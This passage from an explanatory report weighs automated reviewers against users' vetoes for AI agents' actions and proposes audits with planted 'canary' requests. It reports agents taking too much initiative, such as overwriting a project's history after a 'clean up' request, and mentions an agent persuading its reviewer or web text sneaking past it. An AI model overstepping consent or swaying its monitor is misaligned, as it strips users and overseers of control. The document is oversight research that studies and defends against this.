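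That information may not reach the reviewer. In Anthropic's first account of its reviewer, the model received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and makes it harder for malicious text on a web page to influence the decision. But if the storage provider's last page warned that the files would be deleted, the reviewer would not receive that warning.

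Anthropic also examined why its reviewer missed real cases of agents taking too much initiative. In most of the misses it looked at, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, so getting better at recognising danger would not fix them. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

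The reviewer could also learn each user's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share. They used each person's earlier answers, along with those of similar people, to predict the rest. The predictions were 85.1% accurate, but they allowed 15.2% of the sharing that people would have refused. That share was 30.6% for people with no recorded answers.

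Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only its most confident predictions, but these covered only about a quarter of requests. Newer models would probably do better. However, the test included only data that people said they would always or never share, so it left out cases where they wanted to decide each time. People disagreed most about account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers, where a wrong guess could be serious.

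Suppose that in a year, 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions would be dangerous for anyone, and another 40 are ordinary actions that this household doesn't want. An automated reviewer stops nine actions if it blocks 90% of the dangerous ones and none of the others. If the household's veto also stops 24% of the ordinary unwanted actions, it prevents 9.6 more on average. If each of those costs the household $20, the veto saves about $190 a year, while reading 1,000 announcements takes $25 worth of time. The veto would save much more if one of the actions it stopped were the cloud-storage cancellation.

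The user's veto is therefore worth keeping alongside the reviewer, at least for now. Researchers could test whether this remains true by randomly assigning people who use agents for their own affairs to an automated reviewer, a veto, or both for several months. Afterwards, each person would learn the full consequences of a sample of actions and say which they would have refused.

The researchers should report ordinary unwanted actions separately from generally dangerous ones. If the reviewer alone prevented as many of the ordinary ones as the reviewer and the veto together, and blocked no more wanted actions, the veto would add little protection. If the two together prevented many more, better detection of danger would not replace the user's veto.

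### How to audit a veto

A developer can measure how well a veto works by planting unwanted actions and counting how many the person stops. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such planted errors *canaries*. They suggest that an organisation could respond to missed canaries by giving the person a break, a different task or more training.

Users should agree beforehand to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. The software then inserts a request that breaks one of the user's stated restrictions, and runs nothing whatever the user answers. Each planted request needs a harmless counterpart that looks similar, such as cancelling a storage plan whose files have another copy. Otherwise, a user who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Planted requests should also be rare, because people who expect half their requests to be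 harmful will look harder than usual.

The audit should measure four things:

1. **Catch rate.** This is the share of planted actions that the user stops in time, which is an estimate of *s*. The log should record when each message arrived, when the user opened it and what they answered, and a short question afterwards can check what they understood. The developer can then see which of the five factors is weakest.
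2. **Stop latency.** In a test environment, the developer orders the agent to stop at random moments and times how long it takes for all activity to cease, including queued and delegated work. The slowest stops matter more than the average, because they determine how early a user must object to be safe.
3. **Respected refusals.** After a refusal, the developer leaves other routes to the same result open and applies the test for a usable refusal to the rest of the run and to later runs.
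4. **False stops.** This is the share of wanted actions that failed to go ahead because the user refused, the reviewer blocked them or nobody answered.

Estimating the catch rate requires a reasonably large sample. If users stop 12 of 50 planted actions, the estimate is 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. With 48 of 200, the interval narrows to about 19% to 30%. One household can't take that many tests without becoming suspicious or annoyed. The developer would have to combine results from many users, and the average could hide people who almost never catch anything.

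Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs of fading attention, which can be checked without planting errors. Attention may be fading if people review requests faster while approving just as many, spend no longer on complicated actions, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Auditors can also compare the agent's summaries with its raw logs to check that users are judging what the agent actually did. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to assess staff, and that people may try to improve their measurements rather than their reviews. For example, a user who knows that slow reviews look careful can leave the prompt open for longer.

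To find out what the veto adds to the announcement, the developer needs a comparison group. All participants would receive the same announcements in a test environment where mistakes reduce their payment, but only half would have a working stop button. The others could still prepare, for example by copying files. The difference between the two groups' losses is the value of being able to stop the action.

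The developer can then use the results to choose a level of protection for each kind of action. If users catch 24% of unwanted cloud-storage cancellations, well below the 62% needed for a veto window, the agent should need the user's approval before cancelling. If users also approve most of the harmful requests, the developer should improve the notice or prohibit the action.
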